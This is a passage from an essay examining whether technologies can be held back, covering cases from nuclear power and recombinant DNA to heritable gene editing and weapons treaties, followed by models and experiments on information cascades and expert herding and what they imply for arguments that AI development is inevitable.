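Rick Korzekwa points out in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that preventing people from using a technology also prevents it from improving. Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper this way until around 1970, when opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants and discouraged experiments with new designs. Reactors then stayed expensive, which gave countries another reason not to build them. Restraint can therefore sustain itself for decades without a worldwide ban.

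### Scientists who held back their own work

The most famous example of scientists restraining themselves began with the biochemist Paul Berg. In the early 1970s he learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. He was working with a monkey virus that could cause tumours, and a colleague worried that its genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out, so he stopped. Other researchers carried on, and by the summer of 1973 they had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

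In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied. About 150 scientists and 16 journalists attended the conference seven months later at Asilomar in California. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines, which required some experiments to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* of which only one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

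Asilomar shows that a whole field can stop at short notice without a treaty or a law. But its members gave up only certain experiments, for a limited time, and the organisation that wrote the rules also funded most of the American research. The scientists also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since they feared that politicians would otherwise write the rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubts that the same approach would work for more recent disputes, because the scientists acted before an entrenched opposition had formed, and later controversies involve commercial interests and deep moral disagreements. The experiments turned out to carry little risk, and scientists have since done hundreds of millions of them without a documented harm to public health.

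Heritable gene editing is a harder test because it has both commercial backers and moral opponents. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Flinn (2025) notes in *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* that the practice is illegal in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world. Grace finds it striking that so many countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though editing might make them more competitive.

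In 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a worldwide ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that the technology is ready. But the moratorium would restrict little of their members' work, which is mostly on treatments for people who have already been born, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

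Investors have nevertheless been interested. Undark (2026) lists three startups that hope to edit embryos: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, Bootstrap was reportedly considering trials in Honduras, where it might avoid American rules. Bootstrap and Manhattan have both closed, and an article reposted by the Center attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. This looks more like ordinary business failure than restraint, although the legal risk can't have helped them raise money.

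Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, now runs Origin Genomics, which is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes in embryos and hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Academic research is also advancing. After a group at Columbia University described new work on editing human embryos, the biologist Paul Knoepfler argued for a temporary moratorium on using such methods to make babies (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026). No other edited child has been publicly recorded since He's experiment, so scientists still seem to be refraining from creating edited babies, though more people are preparing to do so.

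Biologists have also begun to oppose the creation of mirror-image bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one of the two. A bacterium made entirely of the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which evolved to recognise the usual ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create such bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought this was at least a decade away from being possible. Nobody is known to have gone against the warning, but this is little evidence of restraint because nobody can make such bacteria yet.

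### Weapons that states gave up

Military rivals have stronger reasons to cheat. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

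This is the worst breach in any of these cases, and it shows that countries can put little trust in a promise nobody can check. Even so, the United States did not restart its own programme when it began to suspect the Soviet Union of cheating. Its nuclear weapons could already deter an attack, so it had less to gain from biological ones. The US government still believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, though Russia denies having one. Most countries have therefore kept to the convention, but probably not all.

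Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun, and says that most were abandoned. Ten countries completed a bomb: the present nine and South Africa, which dismantled its six weapons around 1990. If each programme belonged to a different country, 21 to 28 countries considered or started one but did not finish it. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up Soviet weapons they had inherited.

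Not all of these countries chose freely. Some allies of the United States stopped because it promised to defend them or threatened to withdraw its support, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty made restraint easier by providing for inspections, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew before testing a bomb in 2006. The countries with the largest arsenals have been much less restrained. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

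### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi largely reject the common objection to disarmament that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argue that designing a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully write down, like how to ride a bicycle. If designers retire without training successors, this knowledge disappears, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

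Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is how long other countries took to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945, a spy gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, although British scientists had worked on the American project. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, who insisted that computer programs could not replace their judgement.

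The copying times are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war. An American experiment in the 1960s provides counterevidence. According to Nautilus, a government laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only public information. Experts considered their design workable, but the physicists never had to build it, which is where practical skills matter most.

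A later episode supports MacKenzie and Spinardi. In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s, kept few records, and lost almost all the staff who knew the process. Relearning it took years. But the Americans succeeded, helped by knowing it was possible, and MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that someone could build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Losing the skills makes a technology slower and more expensive to revive, which gives other countries more time to notice, but it doesn't remove the technology for good.

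### The cases compared

| Technology | Incentive | Who could capture it | Means of restraint | Duration | Breaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stratospheric aerosols | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries, about $10 billion a year each | Taboo, lack of funding, protests | Since the 1970s, now weakening | Small balloon releases since 2022 |
| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars a year per country | Power companies and customers; health gains go to everyone | Referendums, phase-outs, costly regulation | Decades, now weakening | Many countries never held back |
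| Human challenge trials | Possibly trillions of dollars during Covid-19 | Vaccine makers, billions of dollars | Ethics committees | Since 1974 in the US | None needed; committees approve some trials |
| Recombinant DNA | Discoveries and, later, new drugs | Individual laboratories | Voluntary moratorium, then guidelines | Seven months, then years of rules | None known during the moratorium; a few under the later guidelines |
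| Heritable gene editing | Prevention of inherited disease | Clinics, companies and parents | Laws and professional norms | Since the 2010s, under pressure | Three children in China |
| Mirror bacteria | Prestige and possible medical uses | A few laboratories | Scientists' warnings | Since 2024 | None known |
| Biological weapons | Military advantage | Individual states | Renunciation and treaty | Since 1969–1975 | Large Soviet programme |
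| Nuclear weapons, in states without them | Security and status | Individual states | Treaty, alliances, threats, force | Since the 1960s | North Korea and several secret programmes |

In the clearest cases of a technology being held back, either few people needed persuading or a cheap alternative was available. The size of the incentive to use a technology explains little alone, since geoengineering has the largest estimated benefit in the table but no country has used it.

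### Does restraint fail against a decisive advantage?

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back technologies such as nuclear power that have good substitutes, but argue that restraint will fail whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. For example, several countries built nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample, but say that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and so provides little evidence about technologies that would give an advantage sooner.

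This is a better theory than simple inevitability, and it fits much of the table. Biological weapons were easier to renounce for countries that had nuclear ones. The theory also fits chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and manufacturers were able to develop substitutes. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists chlorofluorocarbons among its uninvestigated cases.

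Barnett and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the software spread over the internet within a few years. Both governments were willing to use the technology themselves but tried to keep it from others. The examples show that a monopoly is hard to maintain, but not what happens when the leading countries all prefer to go without a technology.

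Their other example is the printing press, which Catholic monarchs licensed and censored without stopping Protestantism. But the Ottoman Empire, one of the great powers of the time, had no Turkish-language press until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg's. Historians disagree about whether the cause was a ban, the influence of scribes or a lack of demand, but the empire went without a very useful technology while its rivals used it. It did eventually adopt the press, as Barnett and colleagues would predict.

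Nuclear weapons are the strongest example for inevitability arguments, but they support those arguments only in part. They seem to give an overwhelming advantage, and every country that was a great power in 1945 eventually built or kept them. Yet most countries that considered building a bomb stopped. Some had a substitute in an American promise of protection, which gave them much of the security that a bomb would have provided. Governments created that substitute deliberately, so whether a technology is irreplaceable can depend on policy as well as physics.

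The reasoning also becomes circular if we decide whether a technology's advantage was overwhelming by looking at whether people developed it. To avoid this, we would have to judge the advantage before we know what happened, which is difficult because Barnett and colleagues do not say how large or how quick an advantage must be to count as overwhelming.

Few technologies have met their condition, however we define it. Two of the three writers had already made a similar argument in 2023. *Explosive growth from AI automation* looks for past attempts to regulate technologies that could raise output tenfold. It calls the record "sparse" because few such technologies have existed, and the closest comparisons it offers are the machines of the Industrial Revolution and the farming techniques of the Neolithic. It concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, but probably not for several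 decades.

None of the cases here clearly refutes the decisive-advantage claim, because in none of them did all the leading powers give up a technology they were sure would be decisive. But a few loosely similar cases can't establish a law of history either. Barnett and colleagues claim only that nobody can forgo such a technology entirely, and they allow that delay may be possible. A delay of ten or twenty years could be very valuable if researchers used it to make the technology safer.

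### Did anyone give up very much?

Sceptics can object that nobody was strongly tempted to develop any of the technologies on the list. A technology may be worth trillions to the world but little to any particular country or company, in which case restraint isn't needed to explain why nobody pursued it. Korzekwa calls this the "biggest reason for doubt" about his own group's cases. He isn't sure whether the temptation in those cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

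Geoengineering could benefit the world far more than it would benefit any one country or company. Heninger thinks that a large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, out of a worldwide benefit of $1–10 trillion. An oil company would gain even less, and a coastal city could protect itself just as cheaply with flood defences. The gains were also uncertain, and a government that expected to make $10 billion a year but might be blamed for every drought could reasonably decide not to proceed.

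The objection is weaker for the other two cases. Pfizer and Moderna each earned tens of billions of dollars from their Covid-19 vaccines, and Heninger estimates that either company would have made billions more in profit by releasing its vaccine two months earlier, if challenge trials could have saved that much time. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would go to the public as cleaner air, but power companies and their customers would also save money, and governments often pay for public benefits. France had similar incentives to Italy but made the opposite choice, so incentives alone cannot explain the difference.

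Restraint can also cause uncertainty about a technology's benefits. We don't know how well stratospheric aerosols would cool the planet, partly because opponents stopped the experiments. Anyone who argues that governments held back only because the benefits were unproven has to explain why they were still unproven after half a century.

Still, the objection makes these cases a poor guide to AI. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each new model.

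AI may also leave less room for failure. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so preventing most of them prevents most of the danger. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, it would not be enough for all but ten countries to hold back, as happened with nuclear weapons.

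## What does it prove that capable people are already working on it?

When many capable people are building a technology, their choice is some evidence that it is feasible and worthwhile, because experts know more than outsiders and could have spent their time on other things. The inevitability argument starts from the stronger claim that the technology must be feasible and worthwhile because they are pursuing it. But a thousand experts provide a thousand pieces of evidence only if each judged the matter independently. If most of them joined because others had, their number is much weaker evidence.

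### How a sensible crowd can be wrong

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates herding, which means copying others instead of acting on one's own evidence, with 100 people choosing one after another between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private hint about which is better, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can tell from this that the first person's hint favoured A. That cancels out her own hint, so she falls back on the general odds and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and goes to A by the same reasoning. All 100 people end up in A, although between them they have overwhelming evidence that B is better.

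Each person in this story reasons sensibly from what they know, but in doing so hides their own evidence from everyone who comes after them.

In the same year, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented a similar model and gave the phenomenon its name. In an informational cascade, each person rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those who chose earlier. We can use the model to calculate how often the crowd makes the wrong choice.

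Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth building or not, and scientists decide in turn whether to work on it. Each has private evidence, such as an unpublished experiment, that points to the right answer two times in three. They can see what earlier scientists decided but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose also that the technology is not worth building. Ann goes first, so she has only her own evidence and follows it. Bob can infer Ann's evidence from her decision. If his evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

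| Ann's evidence | Bob's evidence | Result | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading | Misleading | Both build | 1/9 |
| Misleading | Correct | Both build, after Bob's coin toss | 1/9 |
| Misleading | Correct | Only Ann builds, after Bob's coin toss | 1/9 |
| Correct | Misleading | Only Bob builds, after his coin toss | 1/9 |
| Correct | Misleading | Both decline, after Bob's coin toss | 1/9 |
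| Correct | Correct | Both decline | 4/9 |

Altogether, there is a 5/9 chance that both decline, a 2/9 chance that both build, and a 2/9 chance that they disagree.

Carol goes third. If Ann and Bob disagreed, she knows that their evidence conflicted, so she is in the same position as Ann and follows her own evidence. If they both built, Carol builds too, even if her own evidence is unfavourable, because this combination is more likely when the technology is worth building than when it isn't. If it is worth building, Ann builds with probability 2/3. Bob then builds with probability 5/6, which is the 2/3 chance that his evidence agrees with Ann's plus half of the 1/3 chance that it doesn't. Carol's evidence is unfavourable with probability 1/3. The probability of all three is 2/3 × 5/6 × 1/3, or 5/27. If the technology is not worth building, the same calculation gives 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/27.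 The odds are therefore 5 to 4 in favour of building.

Since Carol would build regardless of her evidence, the next scientist, Dan, learns nothing from her decision. He faces the same choice she did, and so does everyone after him.

Let *w* be the probability that the crowd wrongly builds. Ann and Bob have a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong cascade and a 2/9 chance of disagreeing, in which case the process starts again with Carol. So *w* = 2/9 + (2/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 2/7, or about 29%. A scientist who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching the crowd hardly helps. If 100 scientists instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about three times in 10,000.

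Better evidence reduces the danger but does not remove it. If each scientist's evidence were right nine times in ten, the crowd would still be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 10% for one person alone. Respected experts can increase the danger. If everyone knows that Ann's evidence is even slightly more reliable than theirs, Bob will follow her without tossing a coin, and so will everyone else, leaving the whole field dependent on one person's evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention an old safeguard in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. According to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior ones could not simply copy their elders.

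The model assumes that people see decisions but not the evidence behind them, which is often untrue in science. When researchers publish their experiments, later researchers can add up the evidence, and the field should eventually reach the right answer. But a company that announces its investments and keeps its results secret puts its rivals in almost exactly Carol's position. Banerjee points out that choices also reveal more when people can vary how much they invest. Ann and Bob could only build or decline, but a company can show how convinced it is by putting 1% of its budget into a technology or half.

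The model also explains why agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they worked separately. Six wartime teams derived the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction, and their agreement was good evidence for the formula because most of them could not copy each other. If the teams had watched one another, their agreement might have been little better evidence than a single team's result.

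### Why cascades break

A cascade can involve millions of people and still be fragile. After Ann and Bob have both built, the odds that the technology is worth building are 5 to 2, and they stay there however many people follow, because nobody after Bob adds evidence. If someone then publishes an unfavourable test that is as reliable as one scientist's private evidence, the odds halve to 5 to 4. The next scientist would still build if her own evidence were favourable, but unfavourable evidence would halve the odds again, to 5 to 8, and she would decline. Her decision therefore depends on her own evidence, so later scientists can learn from it.

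Tonsillectomy may be an example. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies showing that it helped. An expert panel in England complained that they did it "for no particular reason and with no particular result". In the late 1960s and 1970s the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden, which suggests that doctors were following their colleagues rather than the needs of their patients. Bikhchandani and colleagues also describe a village in New Mexico where farmers took up a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old kind. The share of farmers growing it rose from nothing to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse.

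Cascades can also lead people to avoid something. Before Crutzen's article on solar geoengineering, some scientists may have taken their colleagues' silence as a sign that the subject was not worth studying, though fear of disapproval was probably more important. The example is a warning to opponents of a technology too, because if the number of people building it is weak evidence of its worth, the number avoiding it may be equally weak evidence.

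Conformity is more stable when it has other causes. If people follow the majority because it punishes dissenters, or because a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, each new follower strengthens the trend. A field with large factories and paying customers is unlikely to collapse because of one unfavourable test, even if it began as a cascade.

### Do people really behave like this?

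Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), with almost the same set-up as the example above. They chose one of two urns at random. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". Six participants took turns to hear the earlier guesses, draw a ball in private, put it back, and guess which urn it came from. Each earned $2 for a correct guess. Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which they were possible under the theory, and some of them settled on the wrong urn.

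*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 later experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people according to a summary by the economist Robin Hanson (*The Wisdom Of Others*). Weizsäcker used the participants' results to work out which choice would have paid best in each situation. When it would have paid to follow others against their own evidence, most people did not. A rational person would abandon their own evidence as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1.

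Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that Weizsäcker's analysis had exaggerated the problem. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the private evidence from the data, even though the experimenters had set it in advance and told the participants what it was. With the true values and a slightly larger dataset, people made the best choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They also earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned them. But they still relied too much on their own evidence, abandoning it only when they had about a 61% chance of gaining by doing so.

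This weakens the cascade argument but doesn't refute it. A participant who sticks to her own evidence may lose money, but she reveals that evidence to everyone after her. Suppose that everyone in the worked example required a 61% chance of being right before going against their own evidence, and knew that the others did too. Bob would no longer toss a coin, and a cascade would begin only when people with favourable evidence outnumbered those with unfavourable evidence by two, or the reverse. The crowd would then be wrong 20% of the time instead of 29%. With Weizsäcker's higher threshold of 68%, a cascade would require a lead of three, and the crowd would be wrong 11% of the time. Real crowds may therefore be considerably more reliable than the theory predicts, but they would still be wrong hundreds of times more often than 100 people who pooled their evidence.

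These averages hide opposite mistakes by well-informed and badly informed people. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, gave participants private evidence that was right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time, then showed them a series of guesses by people whose evidence was right 67% of the time. Those with the best evidence should always have trusted it, because the crowd's guesses never contained enough information to outweigh it. Yet when at least four more people guessed against their evidence than with it, they usually followed the majority. They would have earned more if they had never seen the other guesses. People with the weakest evidence followed the crowd too little.

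This result weakens the hope that the best-informed experts will speak up when a field is heading in the wrong direction, but it comes from guessing games, and people with real experience may do better. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007), in *Information Cascades*, compared students with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade over more than 1,500 decisions and found the professionals better at judging the quality of public information. An earlier version, Alevy, Haigh and List (2003), in *Information Cascades With Financial Market Professionals*, reports that the professionals also joined fewer wrong cascades.

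### Following the crowd to protect a reputation

In a cascade, people copy others because they think the others are probably right. Experts may also go along with a crowd they privately think is wrong. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled this idea with managers who copy each other's investments to protect their careers.

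Suppose employers can't observe directly which managers are capable, but know that capable managers tend to notice the same real opportunities while the others are misled in different ways. A manager who makes the same investment as her rival then looks capable, and if both investments fail, employers may blame bad luck. If she follows her own information and fails alone, she looks incompetent. She may therefore copy her rival even when she has good reason to think he is wrong. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that managers can have this incentive even if capable ones are no more likely than others to receive the same information as each other.

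Reputational herding may be harder to break than a cascade, because even if new evidence privately convinces everyone, being the first to leave may still be unsafe. Herding also makes an expert's participation weaker evidence of what she believes.

Financial analysts are useful for testing this theory because anyone can compare their published forecasts of company profits with the results. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon, in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even when the researchers took accuracy into account. As the theory predicts, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

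Owen Lamont found a similar pattern among economic forecasters in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002). Those who were older and more established made more extreme forecasts. Their forecasts were also less accurate, so we should not assume that a famous dissenter is right just because he can dissent at little risk.

The evidence is mixed. John Graham's *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (1999) found that newsletter writers with good reputations were more likely to copy a leading newsletter, perhaps because they had more to lose. *Who Herds?* (2006), by Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati, concluded that analysts tend to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Hanson suggests this may be because people who copy others appear to lack confidence in their own judgement. The effect of a career on herding therefore seems to depend on what the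 job rewards. The evidence that newcomers herd more is strongest in jobs where employers punish them for standing out. It would be reasonable to expect the same of young researchers who depend on a senior colleague for funding or a reference, but the evidence doesn't show that experts in every field herd.

Rewards for originality can also reduce herding. In one version of Banerjee's model, the first person to find the right answer gets a larger prize, as in academic research or the patent system. People then follow their own evidence for longer, but they may still copy others once enough of them have chosen the same option.

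### Possible, profitable or good for everyone

An expert who joins a project might believe that the technology is possible, that working on it will benefit her, or that the world will be better for having it. Even if every expert judged independently and correctly, we would still need to ask which of these they believed.

Expert activity is most informative about whether a technology is *possible*, but a working example is much better evidence. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, several people with medical or scientific qualifications tried to clone a human, and none produced a child. Present AI models, by contrast, show directly that machines can do many things that once required human intelligence. But thousands of people can work productively on making AI more capable without showing that anyone can control a superintelligence.

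Activity is weaker evidence that a project *will succeed*, because people can profit from projects that probably won't. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a technology that has a 5% chance of returning $40 billion. On average she gets back $2 billion, so the investment is sensible even though she will probably lose her money. Her engineers earn their salaries either way. An outsider therefore can't infer from the money and the staff that anyone involved is confident of success.

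Concluding that the technology is *good for everyone* is a much bigger step. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed many highly trained people. Their work was good evidence that such weapons were feasible and that the Soviet government wanted them, but no evidence that the rest of the world would benefit. The same can be true of a company. If a technology would earn its developer $1 billion and cause $10 billion of damage to other people, a well-informed developer who cares only about profit will build it. More expertise would not change that decision, because the developer has not made a factual mistake.

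Copying can also draw in people with better motives. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people value something differently and don't know each other's preferences, a cascade of copying can lead some of them to adopt what is bad for them. A cautious scientist might see that several laboratories have gone ahead and infer that they found the risks acceptable. But the laboratories may never have looked into the risks, or may not have minded imposing them on others.

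### The people who never joined

Experts who think a technology is hopeless or dangerous usually work on something else, so the people developing it are not a fair sample of informed opinion. The sample would be biased even if each expert decided independently whether to work on the technology.

Suppose 900 scientists independently look into a technology that is not worth building, and their evidence is right two times in three, as before. About 600 of them will decide against it and go back to their other work. The other 300 will have real evidence in its favour and will start building. A visitor to the field will meet 300 capable people who all reached the same conclusion on their own, and may find this very convincing. But she would also need to know how many scientists had looked into the technology and turned it down. If 150 had, then most of those who looked were in favour and the technology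 is probably worth building, but if 600 had, it probably isn't. Scientists who decline a project rarely announce it, so she is unlikely to find out.

The effect is probably strongest for contested technologies, because people then stay away for moral reasons as well as practical ones. Zavos and Antinori were prominent in the cloning debate partly because most fertility doctors didn't want to compete with them. The people trying to clone babies in 2002 all supported doing so, but their agreement was not evidence of what other experts thought.

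People who work on AI are less strongly selected for supporting its development, because some join to make a technology they consider dangerous safer. Evan Hubinger, for example, works at Anthropic, a frontier developer, though he thinks there is a high risk that AI kills everyone. His job there suggests that he takes powerful AI seriously, but we would be wrong to count him as a supporter of the race to build it.

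Others join because they accept the inevitability argument, so their participation is not independent evidence for it. For example, Altman proposed in 2015 to develop AI before Google did. He would have had the same reason to propose this even if he had thought the world would be better off without AI. Citing OpenAI's researchers as proof that AGI is worth building would therefore treat a response to Google as a separate judgement about AGI.

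## How far do researchers follow fashion and race for priority?

In guessing games, people copy each other with only a few dollars at stake and little knowledge of the urn they are guessing about. A scientist can spend years on the problem she chooses, and she knows far more about it. Researchers have therefore used records of scientists' work to study how they choose problems. Most of the good evidence comes from biology, where public databases show who worked on what, and when.

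### Safe questions and risky ones

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used nearly 6.5 million biomedical abstracts to build a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals if the same paper mentioned both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in papers repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed over the period, although the number of untried links for each known one rose from 22 to 188.

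Scientists may repeat known links for reasons other than herding, since most of the untried links were probably worthless and scientists have to repeat each other's work to check it. Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, compared with 11.00 for those with a new link and 12.90 for those with a new chemical. But risky projects fail more often, and a failed project usually receives no citations. If 60% of safe projects led to a paper but only 30% of projects seeking a new chemical did, a safe project would receive 5.0 citations on average and a risky one 3.9.

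On these figures, looking for a new chemical is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 65% of a safe project's. Foster and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they could not check because abandoned projects leave no papers. They suggest that scientists who take risks anyway are hoping for something better than an average number of citations. Winners of 137 scientific prizes did introduce new chemicals more often than their colleagues.

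Two years after the first version of that paper appeared, the same three researchers and a fourth published *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues). They found that biomedical scientists mostly study the immediate surroundings of molecules already known to be important. In their model, scientists would uncover the network of links between molecules faster if they took more risks and repeated each other less, especially in mature fields. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* similarly reports that scientists combine only a small share of the available facts, and tend to choose facts already close together in the citation network.

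James Evans, who worked on both of the chemical studies, partly blames good communication. In *A crowded frontier* he argues that new results now circulate so quickly that scientists work at the same frontier and imagine the same combinations of ideas. One remedy he suggests in UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) is to fund people instead of projects, so that each scientist can mix safe and risky work.

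Cautious researchers can crowd into the same topic even if none of them copies another. If 100 chemists each pick a topic that is easy to publish on, many will pick the same one, and their number will be better evidence about publishing than about the topic. But cautious scientists are also slow to join a new field, so a contested technology may attract too few experts for its promise at first and too many later.

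### After a star dies

Leading scientists can also affect what others work on, but the effect is hard to measure because successful people tend to work in promising fields. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) addresses this problem by comparing the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose eminent scientists survived.

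After a star scientist's death, papers by his or her former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. Within five years the non-collaborators had made up for the loss. They came mostly from other fields and drew on different earlier work. The number of their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

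The results held for sudden deaths as well as expected ones, and the two groups of research areas had followed similar trends beforehand. This is strong evidence that the stars' presence had been keeping good researchers away. Outsiders were apparently reluctant to challenge a famous person in his or her own field, and the stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

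The number of researchers who follow a leading scientist is therefore not unbiased evidence of the merit of that scientist's approach. But the areas did not collapse without their leading scientists, and total output may even have risen slightly. One person's absence changed the direction of the research much more than the amount, as the history of multiple discovery would lead us to expect.

### The cost of coming second

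Scientists who work on the same problem often race to publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists lose when another team publishes first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a shared database where structural biologists deposit models of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Each model stays hidden until the paper is about to come out, so two teams can finish the same protein without knowing about each other. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

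The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or 44% of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists and found them much too pessimistic about the effect of losing a race.

| | What scientists expected | What the data showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
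| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% |

Being scooped does lasting harm, especially to novices. Scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34% fewer. But researchers decide how fast to work based on their fear of being scooped, and that fear is excessive.

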